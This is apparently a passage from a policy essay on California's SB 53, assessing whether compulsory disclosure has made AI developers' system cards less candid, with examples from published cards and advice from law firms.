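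Compulsory disclosure is more dependable than voluntary disclosure because the company cannot choose silence. It works best for test results, where a state can specify exactly what to publish. SB 53 requires only summaries, so a developer can comply with a short and cautious one. But a state that demanded a fuller opinion about risk would be more likely to lose in court under the First Amendment. SB 53's good-faith exception gives a careful developer less reason to withhold an honest judgement.

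System cards published since January 2026 give little sign that the leading developers have gone quiet, as the simplest version of the argument predicts they would. Five months after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a long card for Mythos 5 that still included the unflattering finding about help for well-resourced attackers. In September, OpenAI publicly placed Astra in its highest category of cyber risk.

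These examples do not rule out a subtler effect, because a long card can still be vague on important points, and some companies may have cut sentences from drafts that outsiders never saw. A better test would compare the same developer's cards before and after the law took effect, counting the claims a critic could check against records. Even that comparison might understate the effect for now, because no developer is known to have paid a penalty under SB 53, and companies may write more cautiously after the first one does.

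Lawyers' advice could make companies' public statements more reliable or more vague. Crowell & Moring tell companies to check their public claims about safety against their evidence and how their products behave. A company could follow that advice by correcting its claims or improving its evidence, and readers would benefit either way. But Pao and colleagues' advice to use plain language in public encourages vagueness.
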